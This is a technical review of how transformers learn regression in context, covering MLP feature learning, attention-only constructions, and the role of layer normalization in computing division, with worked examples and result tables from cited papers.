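*Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies how an MLP placed before linear attention learns its features. Each target is v·f(x), where f maps an input x to k features and is the same for all prompts, while v changes from prompt to prompt. The network has to learn f during training and estimate v from each prompt.

The analysis makes three simplifying assumptions. The prompts are infinitely long, which removes sampling error. The MLP is infinitely wide (the mean-field limit), so training it amounts to changing a probability distribution over neurons. Attention trains so much faster than the MLP that it always has the best weights for the current features. Under these assumptions, the loss measures how well a linear function of the learned features can reproduce the true features.

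The single-feature case illustrates the result. If the true and learned features both have mean square one and the average of their product is c, the best linear fit leaves a loss of (1 − c²)/2. The slope with respect to c is −c, which is zero only at c = 0, where the learned feature carries no linear information about the true one. The loss is highest there, so any small change in c lowers it.

Kim and Suzuki prove the analogous statement for k features and smooth, bounded activation functions. Every point where the gradient is zero either is a global minimum or has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so training cannot get trapped in a bad local minimum. At a global minimum, the MLP has learned f up to an invertible linear map, which attention can undo, so the network predicts correctly for any new v. For a function outside the span of the features, the network returns the closest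 function within the span.

They also argue that training almost always avoids the saddle points, though they describe this argument as formal rather than fully rigorous, because "almost all" starting distributions has no standard definition. They prove a convergence rate that holds once the loss is below a threshold set by the weakest true feature, for a modified training process that sometimes replaces a small fraction of neurons with new random ones. The time to reach an error ε is then at most of order k²/ε and does not depend on the input dimension. These are the strongest results on reachability for MLP features, but we can conclude little from them about finite networks in which attention and MLP train at similar speeds.

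### Putting the nonlinearity after attention

In a standard block, the MLP comes after attention. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares placing the nonlinearity before and after attention on the same single-index task. One model applies a fixed set of nonlinear features to each input, then linear attention. The other applies linear attention to the raw inputs, then passes the resulting number through a learned nonlinear function.

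The second model works because attention first estimates the projection w·x_q, up to scale and noise, and the learned function then turns this estimate into a prediction. This requires the shape f to be the same in every prompt and to have a linear part. Without a linear part, attention outputs zero, so in the case of the parabola, no function of that output can recover x_q².

When these conditions hold, the prompt can be much shorter. With features before attention, the model must estimate a separate coefficient for every feature, so learning the degree-k part of f takes on the order of d^k examples. With the nonlinearity after attention, about d examples are enough for all degrees. Gu and colleagues used a target with three quarters of its variance in the linear part and one quarter in the quadratic part. With 32 examples per input dimension, their formulas give errors in high dimensions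 of 0.28 for features before attention and 0.05 for the learned function after it. The scaling with d is proven for unlimited training data and tasks. Their other predictions rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and match simulations well.

With few training tasks, how the two models compare depends on what is tested. Gu and colleagues trained both models in 32 dimensions on only 24 distinct tasks, with 1,024 examples per prompt.

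| Training prompts | Test tasks | Features before attention | Learned function after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | seen in training | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.675 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | seen in training | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.657 | 0.354 |

The model with 559 fixed features has far more attention weights to train. With enough data, these let it fit the 24 training tasks more closely, but it generalizes much worse to new tasks. Its advantage is that longer test prompts always make it more accurate. In the model with a learned function after attention, that function is fitted to the noise level of the training prompts, so a change in prompt length can reduce accuracy.

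Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, put a two-layer MLP after linear attention. They train the first layer with a single gradient step and the second layer fully. They prove that, as the dimension, prompt length, number of training prompts and MLP width grow together, the model has the same error as one whose activation is a finite-degree polynomial plus noise. In simulations with 80 input dimensions and ReLU targets, a degree-four polynomial model closely matched the trained model, and both outperformed linear attention.

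Each hidden unit of this model's MLP takes as input its own linear combination of all products between the query's entries and attention's summary of the examples, as if it had a separate attention head. The MLP therefore doesn't compute features of single inputs. Ordinary MLP layers take as input a token of limited width, so this model gives its MLP more input than a standard block does.

Demir and Doğan trained it on mixtures of two data sources. Performance improved when more of the data came from a source with low noise, or with inputs or tasks concentrated along a particular direction. A larger gradient step in the first layer helped only when the task vectors had a preferred direction. If task vectors point equally in all directions, the step has no recurring direction to learn. They saw the same pattern when predicting star ratings from embeddings of English and German product reviews,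 where larger steps also reduced the error.

### What trained transformers do

Real transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, so most MLPs sit between two attention layers. The models above differ in where the nonlinear layer is and how much of it is trained.

| Model | Position of the nonlinear layer | Training of the nonlinear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, constructions | before attention | none, weights set by hand |
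| Sun and colleagues, experiments | alternating, feed-forward first | full |
| Kim and Suzuki | before attention | full, with attention always at its optimum |
| Gu and colleagues, fixed features | before attention | none |
| Gu and colleagues, learned function | after attention | full, once attention has finished training |
| Demir and Doğan | after attention | one step for the first layer, full for the second |

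In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for the division of labour in complete 12-layer transformers with every weight trained. Each target was w·Φ(x) plus noise, where Φ is a random MLP that stays fixed throughout training and w is new in each prompt. The best possible method computes Φ(x) for every input and runs ridge regression on the results. With 20-dimensional inputs and up to 41 examples, the trained transformers came close to this method's error for feature maps of one to four layers.

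Guo and colleagues then used linear probes, which test whether a linear function of a token's vector at a given layer can recover some quantity. The error in recovering Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and rose in the upper ones, while the error in recovering the ridge prediction fell steadily. Deeper feature maps took more layers to compute. In the clearest case, a four-layer Φ, the features appeared at layer 5, moved onto the label tokens at layer 6, and the regression began at layer 7.

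Probes show that information is present at a layer but not that later layers use it. For stronger evidence, Guo and colleagues took a transformer trained with a three-layer Φ, removed its first four layers, and gave the remaining layers ordinary linear regression problems through a small, newly trained input layer. When the input layer was a one-layer transformer, the combined model was nearly optimal. A one-layer transformer trained alone did no better than a trivial predictor, so most of the regression must happen in the upper layers. Linear input layers gave worse but still reasonable results.

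The task makes this outcome more likely because the best method is a fixed feature map followed by a linear fit. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a solution in a full transformer, but not that it would do so for decision trees, whose splits change from prompt to prompt.

The split between computing features and fitting the regression is also less simple when the features depend on several tokens. In a second task, each vector in a sequence depended on the three before it, so the network first had to bring those vectors together. Probes found the previous vector in the current token at layer 3 and the one before that at layer 4, and the full features only became accurate over layers 4 to 6. Attention therefore collects the inputs before the MLP and fits the coefficients after it. When several feature maps were possible and the network had to infer from the prompt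 which one applied, some networks appeared to run the regressions first and then choose between their predictions.

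## What else do MLP layers do, and can the model do without them?

Besides computing nonlinear features, an MLP layer can store what the training tasks have in common or determine what attention extracts from the prompt next. Another proposal is that the effect of the whole prompt can be described as a change to the MLP's weights. However, several constructions show that attention alone could replace an MLP, and some small trained transformers perform quite well without MLP layers.

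### Starting the gradient step from an average task

In most of the regression tasks so far, the weight vectors were spread evenly around zero, so zero was a sensible place to start a gradient step. Suppose instead that they vary around a nonzero average β. One step from β gives the prediction

ŷ_q = β·x_q + (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − β·x_i)(x_i·x_q)

The first term is the average task's prediction. The sum corrects it using the difference between each label and the average task's prediction for that label.

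Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, showed that linear attention followed by a linear map can compute this. With the same tokens as in the linear construction, attention again adds (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q) to the query's label slot. It also subtracts a matching sum from the query's input slot, which then holds

x_q − (η/N) Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_q)

The map after attention takes the dot product of this slot with β and adds the label slot. Multiplying out gives the formula above.

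Attention alone can produce the correction, because its value matrix can turn each y_i into y_i − β·x_i. But it cannot produce β·x_q, because the model's output comes from the label slot, which starts at zero for the query, and the query token does not attend to itself. The vector x_q stays in the input slot until the later map moves it to the label slot.

If the rule in the four-point context is y = 2.3x and the average slope is 2, a step from zero gives a slope of 1.53, and a step from the average gives 2.2. Both use a step size of 0.27, which was optimal for such short prompts.

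The map that Zhang, Wu and Bartlett call an MLP has no activation function, so its two matrices multiply into one. Only one row of that matrix affects the output, so a single hidden unit is enough. The theorem therefore applies equally to a learned linear readout of the whole query token.

Without the map, the lowest achievable error is higher by at least

(2 / (3(N+1))) · E[(β·x)²]

With 40 examples, 20 uncorrelated inputs of variance one and every entry of β equal to 10, this gap is at least 32.5. It shrinks as 1/N because the weights can be determined from a long prompt without using the average. With the map, the lowest error does not depend on β.

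Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also prove that the best weights for the block always implement one gradient descent step starting from the tasks' average, with a matrix as the step size. Gradient flow finds this solution if it trains the starting point and the step size directly. They leave open whether training the block's actual matrices finds it too.

They also trained six-layer GPT-2 models, with softmax attention and ordinary nonlinear MLPs, on 20-dimensional regression with 40 noiseless examples. The table shows the losses.

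| Average weight vector | With MLP layers | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| every entry 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| every entry 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The labels in the second row have a mean square of about 2,020, so the model without MLPs still learned most of the task. The theorem explains the direction of the result but probably not all of it. Tokens in GPT-2 can attend to themselves, so attention can pass on β·x_q, but the model may not have learned to do this.

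### Context as a change to the MLP's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the observation that context reaches an MLP layer only through its input. Let f be the vector that enters the MLP at the query token when the prompt contains nothing but the query, and let g be the vector that enters when the examples are there too. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W. A changed matrix W + ΔW gives the same result without the examples if

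(W + ΔW) f = W g

One solution, for any nonzero f, is

ΔW = W (g − f) fᵀ / |f|²

Since fᵀf = |f|², multiplying ΔW by f gives W(g − f), which is exactly the missing part. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before. The matrix ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Of all the matrices that work, it has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it doesn't change how W acts on vectors perpendicular to f.

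For example, in the four-point context with y = 2x, suppose one row of W is (0, 1), which reads the label slot. At the query 3, linear attention with η = 0.4 changes the query token from f = (3, 0) to g = (3, 6). The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), whose first entry is the slope that the gradient step learned. The new row (2, 1) multiplied by (3, 0) is 6.

The identity works just as well for the averaging softmax head with ω = 1:

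| Attention | Query | Value written to the label slot | Slope in ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| linear | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| softmax | 1.5 | 3.57 | 2.38 |
| softmax | 3 | 3.90 | 1.30 |

The softmax head has not fitted any single slope to the examples, and its implied slope changes with the query. (With several input dimensions, ΔW depends on the query even for linear attention, because it contains only the part of the learned weight vector that points along the query.)

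In a standard transformer block, the residual stream also carries the context's effect past the MLP. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) accounts for this with a second change, which shifts the MLP's output bias by the difference that context makes to the residual stream. It takes f and g to be the full inputs to the MLP, after layer normalization. With both changes, the identity holds for every token position and every block of a transformer that normalizes the input to each sublayer. In a five-layer model trained on two-dimensional regression, the formula's predictions matched the model's. The query token's updates showed no particular alignment between blocks.

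### Why the identity does not imply gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues go on to add the examples one at a time. Each new example changes ΔW, which produces a sequence of weight matrices, and they write each change as a gradient step. This is always possible. If step i adds the matrix G_i, define the loss

L_i(W) = −trace(G_iᵀ W) / h

The gradient of this loss is −G_i/h, so a step of size h adds exactly G_i. The loss is constructed from the update, without reference to the task, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in a remark. They also note that the result holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for any weights, including untrained ones. It even holds with a recurrent network in place of attention. Because the result holds for untrained networks, it cannot show what training has produced.

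The formal gradient is a real gradient for one choice of weights. With linear attention and an MLP reduced to the single row (ω₀, −1), Dherin and colleagues recover one least-squares gradient step starting from ω₀. This step gives the same predictor as the step from an average task, with ω₀ in the role of β.

The experiments provide more evidence about trained networks. They compared the implicit updates in a transformer trained on linear regression with the updates from finetuning its MLP weights by stochastic gradient descent on the same examples. Test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the updates remained highly aligned. The alignment is the more informative finding, because any method that fits the examples would lower the test loss.

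In a one-layer block, they also fitted a single fixed update to as many as 100 queries for the same prompt. With enough queries, the update also approximated the block's output on new queries. No single slope describes the softmax head in the table, so it would do badly on this test. A network that solved least squares exactly would also pass, so the test supports some kind of linear fit but not gradient descent specifically.

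The updates shrank steadily as the prompt grew when the model used attention, but became erratic when a recurrent layer replaced it. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks struggle to learn in context. But an update's size reflects how much one more example changes the layer's output, which shrinks for any kind of average over the prompt, including a kernel smoother.

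### Choosing what attention measures next

An MLP that computes features applies the same function to every prompt, but *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies a network whose MLPs respond to information that earlier layers have extracted from the current prompt.

Raj and Reddy limit how many numbers attention may extract. In their regression task, each number is an average of y_i (a·x_i) over the examples, for some direction a. In a long prompt, this is a noisy measurement of a·w. A one-layer network has to fix all its directions in advance. In a deeper network, an MLP can use the measurements so far to set the next direction, and attention then averages over the examples again. A final MLP turns the accumulated measurements and the query into a prediction. Raj and Reddy call this process adaptive inference.

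Whether it helps to adapt measurements to earlier results depends on the task distribution. If w is Gaussian, the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on the measurement's direction but not on its result, so choosing every measurement in advance works just as well. In that case, neither depth nor MLP layers improve on a single linear attention layer with the same budget.

Raj and Reddy therefore built a task where results matter. Each possible w corresponds to one of the 256 paths through a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the tree's 255 branching points has its own coordinate in w, and only the coordinates along the path are nonzero. The sign of each nonzero coordinate gives the turn at that point, and its magnitude is about 0.71 times that of the one before.

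An adaptive network measures the coordinate at the root, uses its sign to determine the first turn, and then measures the one relevant coordinate at the next level. A one-layer network can't determine in advance which coordinate will be relevant. It can measure the sum of all coordinates at a level, which has the right sign but includes the noise from every coordinate. At the fourth level the signal is 0.25, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one coordinate and 0.28 for the sum of eight. Raj and Reddy estimate that, because of noise, the summing strategy stops working after about three levels and the adaptive one after five or six.

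Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of linear attention network with equal measurement budgets: a deep one that takes one measurement per layer, a one-layer network with MLPs, and a one-layer network without them. On Gaussian tasks, all three had about the same error. On the tree task, the one-layer network with MLPs beat the one without, since the best estimate of w is a nonlinear function of the measurements. The network with MLPs matched the error of the best non-adaptive strategy Raj and Reddy could compute. The deep network did better still once the budget exceeded about three measurements.

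The deep network remained worse than the simple strategy of following the path, and neither longer prompts nor deeper MLPs closed the gap. Training thus produced an adaptive method, even though a better one was possible.

An intervention gives direct evidence of adaptation. Raj and Reddy ran the deep network on a prompt from one leaf of the tree, recorded the keys its MLPs produced, and substituted them for the network's own keys on a prompt from another leaf. The error rose sharply when the two paths separated early and the replacement began in an early layer. It rose little when the keys came from a nearby leaf or the replacement began in a late layer.

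The theory omits softmax, and the main experiments use an unusual architecture in which the MLPs set the attention keys directly. Raj and Reddy repeated the tree task with conventional linear and softmax attention, and depth still helped in both, but they repeated the key replacement only with linear attention. A softmax head is harder to fit into the budget because it can extract a different number for each query. All the deep networks had MLPs, so the comparison shows that depth helps but not that MLPs are necessary for the choosing.

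### Imitating MLP layers with attention

In principle, attention can do everything an MLP layer does. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove this one neuron at a time, for the activation function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). They add a constant token to the prompt and let a head attend only to the current token and this constant one. If z is the neuron's input, the head gives the two tokens the scores 0 and −z. The softmax weight on the current token is then

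1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The current token has value z and the constant token has value zero, so the head returns SiLU(z). For z = 2, the head gives weight 0.88 to the current token and 0.12 to the constant token, and the output is 1.76. A rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of the GELU, so the construction also approximates GELU networks.

This does not contradict the theorem of Sun and colleagues that stacked linear attention can only make linear predictions, because the construction uses softmax and each token attends to itself.

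Replacing an MLP layer with attention takes one head per hidden unit. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads and would need 49,152 more, each with internal dimension one. These heads also need an unusual attention mask. Huben and Morris show how to encode the mask in the weights instead, but for GPT-2 their bound requires weight entries with magnitudes of about 1.6 billion, which would make training difficult. They say it is unknown whether such a model could compete in practice. The proof shows what attention can express, but gives no reason to expect that training would find this construction.

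*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to build the features for nonlinear regression. Attention scores are products of token entries, so a token that attends to itself can compute x². Repeating this gives all powers up to x^d in a number of blocks proportional to log d. A final linear attention layer fits the coefficients with one preconditioned gradient step, as in the constructions with MLP features.

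Their attention uses ReLU instead of softmax, which is convenient for splines, functions made of polynomial pieces. For straight pieces, the features are tent functions such as

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The tent function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then returns to 0 at x = 2. Three heads compute one tent for one token, so a single attention layer can build all the tents with no MLP. The polynomial version still needs a small feed-forward layer to remove constants that the construction adds to keep the ReLU inputs positive.

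Each head serves a single token, so the number of heads grows with the prompt's length. With 128 examples and five intervals, the spline construction uses 2,322 heads. Hsu and colleagues prove error bounds for the network with the lowest training loss, but they don't prove that gradient descent finds this network. They expect practical models to need far fewer heads, and their trained models with four heads per block improved with data at a similar rate to models whose number of heads grew with the prompt.

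### In-context learning without attention

MLPs can also replace attention for combining information across tokens. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained ordinary MLPs on whole prompts, so that every hidden unit could combine information from all the examples. They also trained MLP-Mixers, which alternate between MLPs that work across tokens and MLPs that work within each token.

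On linear regression in eight dimensions, the plain MLP and the Mixer both came close to the error of the best ridge regression, given enough training compute. Transformers were somewhat better at low compute. With more than 26 examples in the prompt, the plain MLP failed, and its error approached that of always predicting zero, while the Mixer stayed near the optimum. On a classification task, plain MLPs matched transformers at high compute and had slightly lower loss at low compute. Plain MLPs also needed less compute than transformers on some tasks from psychology, such as finding the odd one out among several points.

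All three architectures memorized the training weight vectors when there were only a few distinct ones, but switched to a general procedure close to ridge regression when there were many. The transformer switched slightly earlier.

These results show that training can produce an MLP that learns in context, which is stronger than a proof that such an MLP exists. They provide little evidence about the MLP layers inside a transformer, though, because those layers process each token separately and cannot compare examples. Tong and Pehlevan used only synthetic tasks and left open how such networks compare with transformers at scale.

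### Training transformers without MLP layers

Hsu and colleagues trained transformers without MLP layers on random degree-four polynomials in one variable, using four blocks with four heads each. Removing the MLP layers raised the error only slightly. On piecewise linear functions, two-block softmax and ReLU models without MLPs improved at similar rates with more data, while purely linear attention was noticeably worse. A nonlinearity inside attention was therefore enough for these tasks. The errors alone are not enough to tell whether the softmax models built features or smoothed the labels, and smoothing is easy with a single input variable.

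The GPT-2 models of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett did have far higher loss without MLPs, but only when the tasks shared a large average. When the average was zero, the loss stayed low. The random polynomials of Hsu and colleagues also had coefficients spread evenly around zero, so their models had no common starting point to store. Both sets of results fit the idea that small transformers rely on MLP layers mainly for what the training tasks share, although the two experiments also differ in input dimension, depth and the kind of function learned. Training the polynomial models on functions that vary around one large, fixed polynomial would test this idea more directly.

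## What does normalization let the network compute?

Normalization discards the size of a token's vector, but it gives the network two operations that are useful for regression. It puts all token vectors at the same distance from zero, so attention can compare them by distance, and it divides each vector by a number computed from that vector.

### Vectors on a sphere

After RMSNorm without learned weights, the mean square of a vector's D entries is one. The vector therefore has length √D and lies on a sphere. Layer normalization also makes the entries add up to zero, which confines the vector to a slice through the centre of that sphere. For two vectors a and b on the sphere,

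|a − b|² = 2D − 2 a·b

so the largest dot product belongs to the nearest vector. Equal lengths are also what a softmax head needs to be an exact Gaussian kernel smoother.

Most implementations then multiply each entry by a learned weight, called a gain, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Vectors on an ellipsoid differ in length, so dot products rank them by distance only if the query and key matrices undo the stretching.

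In the four-point context with y = 2x, a very sharp softmax head returned 4 for the query x = 1, although the example at x = 1 has the label 2. The table shows the dot products with this query when each token also contains a constant 1 and RMSNorm is applied to the pair (1, x) before attention compares tokens.

| x_i | Label | Dot product without RMSNorm | Pair after RMSNorm | Dot product with RMSNorm |
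|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −1 | (0.63, −1.26) | −0.63 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | (0.63, 1.26) | 1.90 |

The example at 1 now has the largest dot product, so a sharp head returns the correct label. Without the constant, RMSNorm would turn every positive input into 1. Even with the constant, normalization distorts distances. The inputs 1 and 2 end up 0.45 apart on the sphere, but 10 and 20 only 0.07 apart, so attention can hardly distinguish large inputs.

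### Division

Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so a stack of linear attention layers can only compute polynomials in the prompt's entries. With one input variable, the least-squares slope is C/V, where V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. No polynomial equals this ratio for every prompt, though repeated gradient steps can approach it.

Layer normalization can compute the ratio, as Akyürek and colleagues had already used it to divide. Suppose a layer has written the vector

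(V, εC, −εC, −V)

for some small number ε. The entries add up to zero, and their standard deviation is √((V² + ε²C²)/2). If ε is small, this is close to V/√2. Layer normalization therefore turns the second entry into about √2 εC/V, and a fixed output weight of 1/(√2 ε) recovers the slope.

The four-point context has V = 2.5 and C = 5, and its correct slope is 2.

| ε | Vector before normalization | Standard deviation | Recovered slope |
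|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5) | 2.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | (2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5) | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | (2.5, 0.05, −0.05, −2.5) | 1.77 | 2.00 |

If the inputs double and the rule stays the same, V becomes 10 and C becomes 20, so the recovered slope is still 2. The linear layer with a fixed learning rate learned a slope of 8 in that case.

### Least squares in two layers

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses this division to build a network that computes the least-squares line, including its intercept. The network has two layers of linear attention with two heads each, four entries per token and no MLP. It applies layer normalization to the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, and a mask excludes the query token from all sums over the examples.

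The first layer centres the data. Attention sums the inputs, the labels and a constant 1 over the examples. The 1s add up to the number of examples, which is much larger than the other entries because the network scales inputs and labels down by ε. Normalization therefore divides the sums by the number of examples, giving the means x̄ and ȳ. The layer subtracts these means from every token.

In the second layer, one head computes C and multiplies it by the token's own centred input, x − x̄. The variance enters through the other head, which adds up the squared centred inputs and writes V and −V into the two remaining entries. Together the heads produce

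(V, εC(x − x̄)/√2, −εC(x − x̄)/√2, −V)

Since V is by far the largest entry, the standard deviation is about V/√2. Normalization turns the third entry into −ε(C/V)(x − x̄), which the layer adds to the label slot. The query's label slot started at zero and contains −εȳ after centring. It now holds

−ε (ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄))

and a final multiplication by −1/ε gives the least-squares prediction.

For example, if the inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the rule is y = 2x + 1, then x̄ = 2, ȳ = 5, V = 2.5 and C = 5, so C/V = 2. At the query 3 the network returns 5 + 2·(3 − 2) = 7, which is correct. The pair of softmax heads that approximates a gradient step would lose the intercept.

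This accuracy requires very uneven weights, which Hagiwara notes have to be either close to zero or extremely large. With 50 examples and ε = 1/2,500, some weights in the construction are around 125,000.

An earlier version from July 2026, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), has no mask and relies on long prompts to make the query's effect on the sums negligible. In the original four-point context the effect is large. The query 3 and its empty label would enter the means, V and C, and the network would predict about 2.6 instead of 6.

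### What the trained networks did

Hagiwara trained the network with the mask ten times, each with new data and initial weights. Each prompt had 50 examples with standard normal inputs, a random slope and intercept, and label noise of variance 0.04. The training target was the least-squares prediction, and Hagiwara penalized the absolute size of the output weights to encourage a compact solution.

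If a trained network divides as in the construction, the standard deviation in its second normalization should be proportional to V. Hagiwara therefore measured the correlation between the reciprocals of these two quantities at the query token over 1,000 new prompts. The table lists the runs by their mean squared distance from the least-squares prediction.

| Run | Error (millionths) | Correlation |
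|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 95 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 101 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 114 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 269 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 307 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 3,176 | 0.22 |

The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs. One of them had the lowest error, but the other, which had the highest correlation, had the sixth-lowest error. The runs with the second- and third-lowest errors had correlations below 0.5. A low error therefore doesn't require normalization that tracks the variance, and ten runs are too few to establish that such normalization helps.

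The July experiment had a similar outcome. Two of ten runs had a correlation above 0.9, but the run with the lowest error had a correlation of 0.51. Hagiwara concluded that the network must have another way to solve the task.

These networks may approximate the division. With 50 standard normal inputs, V usually lies between about 0.6 and 1.4, and a polynomial can approximate 1/V well over such a short range. Gradient descent approximates 1/V by repeated multiplication. In Hagiwara's comparison, four steps of gradient descent on the slope with the best learning rate had an error of 61 millionths, almost the same as the best trained network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for that many steps, which is a reason to think the best network did divide.

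A closer analysis of that run supports this. Hagiwara fitted the network's output with a sum of ten terms, and only the three terms of the least-squares formula had substantial coefficients, all within 0.003 of their correct values. Much of this agreement is guaranteed by the training target, so the correlation of 0.97 inside the network is more informative. The construction takes both the slope and the constant term from the query token, whereas the network took the slope from the query token but much of the constant term from the example tokens.

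Testing the ten networks on inputs twice as large would better distinguish the two explanations, because exact division would still give the right slope and a polynomial fitted to variances near one would not. It would also be useful to train the network on ordinary noisy labels, without the penalty, to see whether the division appears. Hagiwara leaves both changes to future work.

### Where normalization gets in the way

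Von Oswald and colleagues found that layer normalization made linear attention worse at regression. They tested one model that normalized the tokens before a single linear attention layer, and another that normalized them only between two such layers. Neither model matched the loss of gradient descent with one step per layer, and both fitted functions less similar to gradient descent's than plain linear attention did. Adding heads did not help much. They argue that normalization removes information about the inputs and labels.

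The effect is easy to see in tokens with one input and one label. If y = sx, RMSNorm turns every example token (x, sx) into ±√2 (1, s)/√(1 + s²), whatever the size of x. The product of input and label, which a gradient step averages, becomes

2s/(1 + s²)

This is 0.8 for a slope of 2 but only 0.38 for a slope of 5, so the steeper rule produces the smaller update. Normalization also maps the query tokens (3, 0) and (30, 0) to the same vector, so the layer adds the same number to both label slots. Von Oswald and colleagues used ten input dimensions, where random tokens differ less in relative length, which probably made normalization less harmful.

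The same loss of scale could help when inputs are larger than in training. If all inputs double and the rule stays the same, the normalized example tokens do not change, so the update cannot grow out of control. Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that layer normalization acts as data normalization and improves generalization to larger inputs and labels. In their tests, the normalized models beat gradient descent on much larger inputs. Gradient descent was a weak baseline, though, because it kept the learning rate tuned to the training range and failed badly on these inputs.

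Innocenti and Achour also found that, for many hyperparameter settings, good generalization on linear regression was harder to obtain when they added normalization to their five-layer transformers. They describe this as strange but give no figures for the comparison. Their training runs lasted only 100 steps, so the difficulty may lie in early training.

### Gains that fall to zero

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked how normalization weights changed during training in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalization. The model trained for 500,000 steps and learned linear regression in four dimensions from prompts with up to eight examples.

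By step 40,000, the model had learned to use the examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, many of the 64 gains in the final normalization fell to zero, as did many of the weights that compute the prediction from the normalized vector. The prediction then depended on only a few entries of that vector. This collapse of gains later spread to earlier normalizations, especially the one before the first attention layer. The training objective did not penalize large weights, so the collapse came from the training process itself.

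Over the same period, predictions on typical prompts kept improving, but predictions got worse on unusually large inputs, those with more than about three times the training variance. Von Oswald's result is compatible with this because it compares a normalized model with gradient descent, while Hoogland and colleagues compare a model with itself earlier in training.

The collapse and the decline happened at about the same time, but the evidence doesn't show that one caused the other. Both could be effects of the model specializing in its training distribution. A direct test would be to train the model with all gains fixed at one. If it still got worse on large inputs, the collapse could not be the cause.

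The problem seems to be specific to large inputs. Performance on unusually large weight vectors, which also produce large labels, kept improving throughout this period. This weakens the simplest causal explanation, in which final normalization already limits the size of outputs and reading from fewer entries leaves the model unable to produce large ones.

The collapse also doesn't remove the division. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance from all entries before it applies the gains, so an entry with a gain of zero still affects the result through them. The entries V and −V in Hagiwara's construction play a similar role, since the network needs them for the denominator but never reads them out. The collapse is therefore compatible with a network that divides, but it isn't evidence that the network does so.

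### Normalization instead of the softmax denominator

Softmax attention already divides by a denominator. Some language models with linear attention, such as TransNormer, leave out this denominator and apply RMSNorm to the attention output instead.

In the four-point context, let the scores be x_i·x_q and the values (y_i, x_i). At the query 3, linear attention sums to (60, 30), which RMSNorm rescales to (1.26, 0.63). The ratio of the two entries is the slope, 2. Listing every example twice or doubling all the inputs changes the sums but not the normalized output, so RMSNorm makes the output independent of prompt length, as the denominator does in softmax.

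Unlike softmax weights, the scores can be negative, so the output is not a weighted average of the values and the averaging limit does not apply. But RMSNorm removes the size of the query, so the output is the same for a query of 3 and a query of 30. A later layer has to turn the normalized output into a slope and multiply that slope by the query, which is still in the residual stream.

### How constructions treat normalization

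Most of the constructions in the earlier sections leave out normalization. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to treat it when setting a transformer's weights by hand.

One way to limit the effect of layer normalization is to store each entry together with its negative. The vector (x, −x) always has mean zero, so layer normalization without an offset and with equal gains only rescales it. If all later layers scale in proportion to their input and the output depends only on which score is largest, the rescaling doesn't change the output. This works for classification, but a regression model would return a prediction of the wrong size.

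A network can use the division in normalization as part of its algorithm, as Hagiwara does. Adding RMSNorm to Zhang and Cao's looped classifier gives the textbook form of normalized gradient descent. Normalization can also amplify small differences. To compare two nearly equal numbers, a network can subtract them, use an MLP layer to clip each entry of a mean-zero vector to δ or −δ, and then normalize, which turns the entries into 1 and −1 however small δ is.

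Yang and colleagues explain that in a transformer with bounded position information and token-wise operations that cannot change arbitrarily fast, changing one of n tokens changes the output at any other position by at most order 1/n, so the effect shrinks as the prompt grows. Normalization can fully offset this shrinkage only if it divides by the exact standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical constant of 0.00001, an entry of 0.001 grows only to 0.30 instead of 1. The constant has little effect on Hagiwara's division, whose denominator is about V/√2, unless the inputs barely vary.

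## Do complete trained transformers behave like regression algorithms?

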